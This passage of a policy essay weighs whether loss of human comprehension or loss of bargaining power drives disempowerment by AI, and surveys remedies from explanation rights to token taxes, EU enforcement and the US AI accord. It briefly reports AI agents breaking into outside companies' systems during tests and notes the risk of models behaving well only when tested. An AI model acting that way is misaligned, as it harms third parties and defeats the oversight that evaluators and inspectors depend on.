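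Staff who check AI's work have leverage only while their employer insists that a person should understand the code. Human code review has become the main bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and workers at a bottleneck can do a lot of damage by stopping, as the crane drivers did in 2024. But the ports couldn't unload ships without cranes, whereas a software company can remove its bottleneck by deciding that fewer changes need a human reviewer, as the company with the doubled output did. Once a company gives up on understanding its own systems, it no longer depends on the staff who understood them, and they lose their bargaining power.

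The staff's influence would be fading if research could continue at its normal pace for longer when a team was away. If a training run that used to stall within a day could continue for a month, the team would have lost most of its power to disrupt it. Another sign would be if laboratories stopped offering large sums to keep researchers while spending ever more on computers. Public statements wouldn't show the change, because executives can agree with a letter and carry on as before. The share of work that AI does entirely alone, now zero, will matter more than further growth in the share it leads, since a person still has to approve the work it leads.

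Influence based on knowledge might last longer, because former employees can still speak publicly after their jobs are gone. But laboratories replace their models every few months, so the former employees' knowledge will soon be out of date.

### How to tell the two losses apart

AI is causing both losses, often through the same decision. When a manager lets AI finish a task on its own, the person who used to do it becomes less necessary and soon knows less about it. The toy formula for control from the benefits office shows why losing both at once makes the two views hard to test. The table shows control calculated from invented scores for comprehension and leverage, first with leverage as the indispensable factor and then with comprehension.

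| | Comprehension | Leverage | Control if leverage is indispensable | Control if comprehension is indispensable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Both fall | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Only leverage falls | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Only comprehension falls | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

When understanding and bargaining power both fall, the two views predict almost the same loss of control, and no existing measure is precise enough to tell 0.36 from 0.30. Their predictions differ almost threefold when only one falls.

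The current figures also don't measure control. The code review data cover engineers and the payroll data cover young workers, but neither shows whether those people can still change what their employer does. Researchers would need to measure understanding, bargaining power and control in the same group of people.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a test that could measure comprehension. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. Researchers could measure leverage by how long the work continued without those people and what it would cost to replace them. They could measure control by recording each time staff objected to a plan and whether managers changed the plan in response.

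AI companies already employ some people who have bargaining power without much understanding of the models, and others who have the reverse. Technicians who keep a data centre running may know little about the models trained there, but training stops if they all leave. Researchers who study how a finished model behaves may understand it very well, but the company could train the next one without them. Comparing how managers respond to the two groups would be a start on finding out which advantage matters more, but the groups also differ in pay, status and how often they meet the people in charge, which could explain any difference in how managers respond.

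A fairer comparison would vary both understanding and bargaining power at random, like the trial suggested for village clinics. A company could randomly choose which teams get time to study their AI's work until they can explain it, and separately choose at random which teams get AI agents that can finish the work without them. If managers then acted mostly on objections from teams they couldn't do without, however little those teams understood, that would be the best evidence yet for the leverage view.

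## What each account recommends, and where the remedies fail

Nobody has run such a trial, but governments and companies are already choosing remedies. Most remedies are based on the assumption, stated or not, that one of the two losses matters more. If that assumption is wrong, a remedy can work as designed and still leave people without control.

### Helping people understand

The most familiar remedy on the comprehension side is a legal right to an explanation. Companies may not resist it very hard, since explaining a decision is usually cheaper than changing it. But the residents in version B of the benefits office already get good explanations, and on the leverage view these do nothing for them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes the related criticism that rights to transparency, challenge and redress treat each harm as a wrong done to one person,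 so they leave little room to contest how AI shifts power across a whole society.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would instead treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, and build checks and balances among the four. If the leverage view is right, this proposal has a similar problem. People can check the other three powers only if they have leverage over them, and AI may take away most of that leverage.

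Another proposal is to limit how complicated AI's work may become. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be understandable to people, and tracking the complexity of legislation as a warning sign. A parliament could refuse to pass any AI-drafted bill that its members couldn't explain without AI's help. It could do this without anyone else's consent, but it would give up whatever a more complicated law could do better. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the more reason people have to evade it. The rule also wouldn't stop a parliament from passing a short, clear law that left every important choice to the software applying it.

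Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside an AI model and why it gives a particular answer. Laboratories can do this research without a new law, and a city council could use it to check whether its benefits office still shares the council's aims. But companies will hand over work sooner to a system they have good reason to trust. If people's control comes from their bargaining power, successful interpretability research could reduce that control by speeding up their replacement.

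Outside evaluators can work inside a laboratory only if the company lets them in or the law forces it to. Anthropic let METR in, but decided how much of METR's evidence the public could read. Evaluators without the power to stop anything depend on someone else to act on what they find.

### Keeping people needed

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), economists Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer think the best AI policy for workers has little to do with AI. They recommend making unions easier to form, improving social insurance and keeping unemployment low. They point to the late 1990s, when the internet spread quickly and productivity grew faster, yet most American workers got healthy wage rises because employers were short of staff.

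They also describe hiring software of the 2010s that rejected anyone who had been out of work for six months. Banning the software would have helped one unemployed person get a job at another's expense, whereas more spending in the economy would have created jobs for both.

These policies need support from legislators and central bankers, and many employers would oppose them. They also assume that extra spending creates work for people. If AI could do the extra work more cheaply, the spending would mostly pay for more AI. Bivens and Zipperer accept that AI could be the technology that finally hurts most workers, but in March 2024 they saw no evidence of it.

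People also supply the data AI learns from. Some researchers want writers, programmers and other workers to bargain over it collectively, as a union bargains over work. These workers would need a legal right to withhold their data. The customer-support experts whose methods an AI assistant copied had much less to sell once their company had recorded those methods. So bargaining over data gives lasting leverage only where companies keep needing new data from people, perhaps to test whether a model does a job well.

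A tax on AI is harder to classify. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and companies bill customers by the number of tokens they use. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on those bills. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe the government ten cents for each dollar it charged. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so Greece or Argentina could collect it without an AI company of its own.

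A tax on tokens would give AI companies a reason to under-report them. Irwin and colleagues want the firms that own the computers to check the count from outside the model. If that failed, the tax would be an average amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would look inside the model. Neither of the two outside methods works reliably yet. A business could also avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own machines.

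In the Nash example, a machine that nearly replaced the worker gave the firm a fallback of 75 and left her with 22.5. A tax that cut the firm's fallback to 65 would raise her share to 27.5. But Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt services that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. The tax would apply to a consumer's chatbot but apparently not to the AI agent that replaced an analyst, so it would raise money without doing much to keep workers needed. A government that relied on the revenue would also start to resemble an oil state. Irwin and colleagues recognise this danger and conclude that governments should pass the tax while they still have a reason to look after their citizens.

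Davidson's proposal to give everyone capital would require today's owners, or the governments that tax them, to give up a lot of it. If the comprehension view is right, the proposal could also leave millions of small shareholders owning companies they don't control.

People could also keep some leverage if governments kept enough human soldiers and police that the forces could not act without them. But each government would have to agree to this limit on its own power. It would also have to tell its soldiers and police what the machines around them were doing, because they can't tell whether to refuse an order if they don't know what it will cause.

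### Audits with and without penalties

On the joint view, inspectors need the power to punish the violations they find. The European Union now has inspectors with this power over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

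The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查* reported that the office had found the companies' voluntary explanations inadequate. By 15 October the office had not announced any breach or penalty.

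The case may depend on whether the law covers a model that is still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quoted a Commission official as saying that the law applies once a model escapes the test and affects the European market. Some legal experts think it covers only models already on sale, so the companies could challenge the official's reading in court.

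Investigations could also take a long time. Draft rules from October would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine, and six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). By then a laboratory might have replaced the model many times.

Becker's formula gives a rough idea of how much a fine can deter. A company with a turnover of €50 billion risks a fine of at most €1.5 billion. If it has an even chance of escaping punishment, it expects to lose €750 million, so a breach that earns €1 billion would still be profitable. Losing the European market would hurt it far more. But that threat works only because AI companies want Europeans' money, and most Europeans get that money by working. If their wages collapsed and nothing replaced them, the AI Office would have less to threaten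 companies with.

One of the AI Act's newer rules gives individuals a more direct remedy. Since 2 December, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that people can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. Victims who can sue don't have to wait for a regulator to act, but they still depend on a court agreeing to hear their case.

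The United States has chosen audits without penalties. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to control its models' behaviour, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent committee of its board. The accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it creates no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

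On 3 December the companies agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and will "aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit or what makes an auditor independent. A firm could therefore help design a laboratory's controls and then certify them, or agree to an inspection that left out the most serious risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so stricter standards might bring her business, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined.

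In Becker's terms, outside auditors may make a company's directors more likely to hear about a problem, but they don't add a penalty. The company still risks bad publicity, lost customers and action by Congress. That last risk may have grown in November, when Democrats won both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. They also say it is unclear what the new majority will do.

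One bill in Congress would create a permanent AI Safety Board and penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A violation that lasted a year would cost up to about $91 million, which the largest AI companies could easily afford.

Penalties won't help much if inspectors don't understand what they are inspecting. Such inspectors may punish missing documents, which are easy to spot, and overlook a model that behaves well only during tests. Indonesia's road auditors had a similar problem and mostly found faulty paperwork.

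### Writing rights down early

People who trust entitlements want to secure them before AI makes politicians less dependent on citizens. A constitution could guarantee everyone an income, a vote that counts or a human judge. This would need very broad agreement. Amending the American constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. That agreement may be easier to get while politicians still need citizens for taxes and soldiers. A clear text would also give people the common standard that Hadfield and Weingast think they need.

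If the leverage view is right, a later government could ignore the guarantee because nobody could punish it for doing so. If the comprehension view is right, people might not notice the breach. For example, a government that had promised an income "adequate to live on" could nominally keep the promise by changing how its software measured the cost of living.

What the constitution guarantees also matters. A right to an income would protect only people's welfare. A right to vote, or to have a human court overrule an AI system, would protect their control, but those in power would have more reason to weaken that right.

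### Would people look like parasites?

Some of these remedies would preserve jobs or incomes that the economy no longer requires. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed where that could lead in an August 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. A summary of the interview describes people turning from essential producers into "meddlesome parasites" in an economy led by machines.

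Duvenaud imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land, playing no part in the economy. For a long time nobody minds. Eventually land or energy becomes scarce, and the family's way of life starts to look "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings who seem more deserving. He also expects politicians to promise to keep humans in the loop, then break that promise when they find human oversight too ineffective to use. Voters would have no way to get a different policy.

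Supporting people might cost a rich economy very little. If output grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would be enough for people to consume as much as the whole world does today. Duvenaud grants that keeping humans alive could be very cheap, and says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why they would lose even a small income. But machines can't make more land, and he worries about the period when resources like that run short.

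People can produce nothing without being seen as parasites. The court that gave Timothy W. his schooling didn't ask what he would contribute in return. But people can rely on such treatment only if whoever is in charge feels some obligation to them.

There is also a better case for protecting jobs in which a worker's refusal can protect other people than for protecting every job a machine could do. New York's printers, with their slowdowns and long union meetings, gave publishers a strong reason to get rid of them. A police officer who might refuse to fire on a crowd also makes a force less efficient, but citizens have good reason to want that inefficiency. Even then, a government that could run its police without people would need this officer only because the law said so. His leverage would be an entitlement, and he would lose it if the government repealed the law.

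Wiblin saw a tension in Duvenaud's argument, because people without jobs would have more time to make trouble and AI to help them do it. Duvenaud replied that this was why governments would crack down. A state can tolerate some roadblocks when most people have to be at work, but not if a third of the population can protest all day. It would also have less reason to let people move freely once it didn't need them to get to work. But a crackdown would require police who obeyed, which makes human police one of the more urgent things to protect.

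### Income from a state that doesn't need you

Kulveit and colleagues object that taxing AI to pay everyone an income only moves the problem. The state would gain economic leverage over people, who would no longer have economic influence over it.

Duvenaud adds that people living on a fixed amount of money would be like baby birds in a nest, where food for one means less for the others. The government would have to decide whose way of life deserved support, so each group would have a reason to argue against the rest. He concedes that the groups could also unite to demand more money.

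One reply is to pay everyone the same amount by an automatic rule, so that officials have nothing to decide. Alaska has come close to this since 1982, paying residents an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the payment during a budget crisis, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that legislators had to approve the dividend like other spending. Alaskans could not rely on the rule even though they had jobs and votes.

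A more promising reply is to spread people's claims across several countries. If people held shares in their own names in companies and funds in those countries, no single government could cut off all their income at once. They would still depend on states to enforce their property rights, as Kulveit told Davidson, but they would not depend on only one state. People who have lost their wages and have no shares or public payments would have to live on charity, so the objection is a reason to design redistribution carefully rather than abandon it.

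### Countries that automate faster

A country that keeps people involved may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that the states where people have the least power could end up with the strongest economies. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

How serious this is depends on how much the limits slow growth. If a careful country grows by 3% a year and its rival by 4%, the rival pulls ahead by about 21% in twenty years, which the careful country could probably live with. If the rates are 5% and 10%, the rival pulls ahead by a factor of two and a half over the same period, and the careful country may have trouble defending itself.

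A token tax is less exposed to competition than some other remedies because it depends on where the customer is, so an AI company can't escape it by moving its data centre. The company could still ask its government to oppose the tax. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure against a token tax. They suggest that a group of countries introduce it together, since the EU's large market helped it pass its privacy law and AI Act despite American opposition. Exempting business use would also protect exporters from foreign rivals. But taxing business use would do more to keep workers needed, so the exemption makes the tax better able to survive competition but less useful for preserving workers' bargaining power.

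This problem is hardest to solve for armies. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side gives up very little by agreeing to this, because few people make the decision. Each would give up much more by promising to keep large numbers of human soldiers, and would find it hard to check what the other's drones could do alone. Police don't fight foreign police, so a country could keep human officers even if its rivals automated theirs.

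### Helping with both losses, or trading one for the other

A few remedies would help on either view. A law could require AI-run companies to have a named employee who can explain each important system and must approve changes to it. The company would keep some human understanding, and it could no longer remove its reviewers' bargaining power by deciding that fewer changes needed review. The employee might sign whatever she is given, but surprise examinations like those Bodkin and colleagues propose would make that harder. Rivals not bound by the law would still move faster.

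Giving unions or residents' groups a legal right to send in their own auditors would also address both concerns, because the information would reach people who could strike or vote. Whistleblower channels have a similar advantage, because even employees who are easy to replace can use them.

Other remedies improve understanding at the expense of bargaining power, or the reverse. If the city bought an AI that honestly answered any question about the benefits office, it might then dismiss the last auditors and caseworkers, whose main remaining job was to understand the system. Residents would know more than ever, but the office would have lost the only people who could have stalled it by refusing to cooperate. Conversely, workers who refused to let AI learn their methods would be harder to replace, but outsiders would find it harder to see how the work was done.

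| Remedy | Variable it changes | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Right to an explanation | Comprehension | People, or someone acting for them, can punish a bad decision |
| Limits on complexity | Comprehension | The important choices stay in the text that people can read |
| Interpretability research | Comprehension | People keep some power over systems that companies now trust more |
| Outside evaluators in laboratories | Comprehension | They can publish what they find, and someone can act on it |
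| Stronger unions, low unemployment | Leverage | Employers still need people's work |
| Collective bargaining over data | Leverage | AI companies keep needing new data from people |
| Token tax | State income; leverage only if it covers business use | Auditors can count tokens, and the state still answers to citizens |
| Broad ownership of AI capital | Entitlement, and some leverage | States enforce property rights, and owners can judge managers |
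| Human soldiers and police | Leverage | Forces can't act without them, and they know what orders will do |
| Audits backed by penalties | Comprehension and leverage | Inspectors understand the models, and the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Constitutional guarantees | Entitlement | People can recognise a breach, and someone can enforce the text |
| Named employee who must explain and approve | Comprehension and leverage | Regulators test whether the employee really understands |
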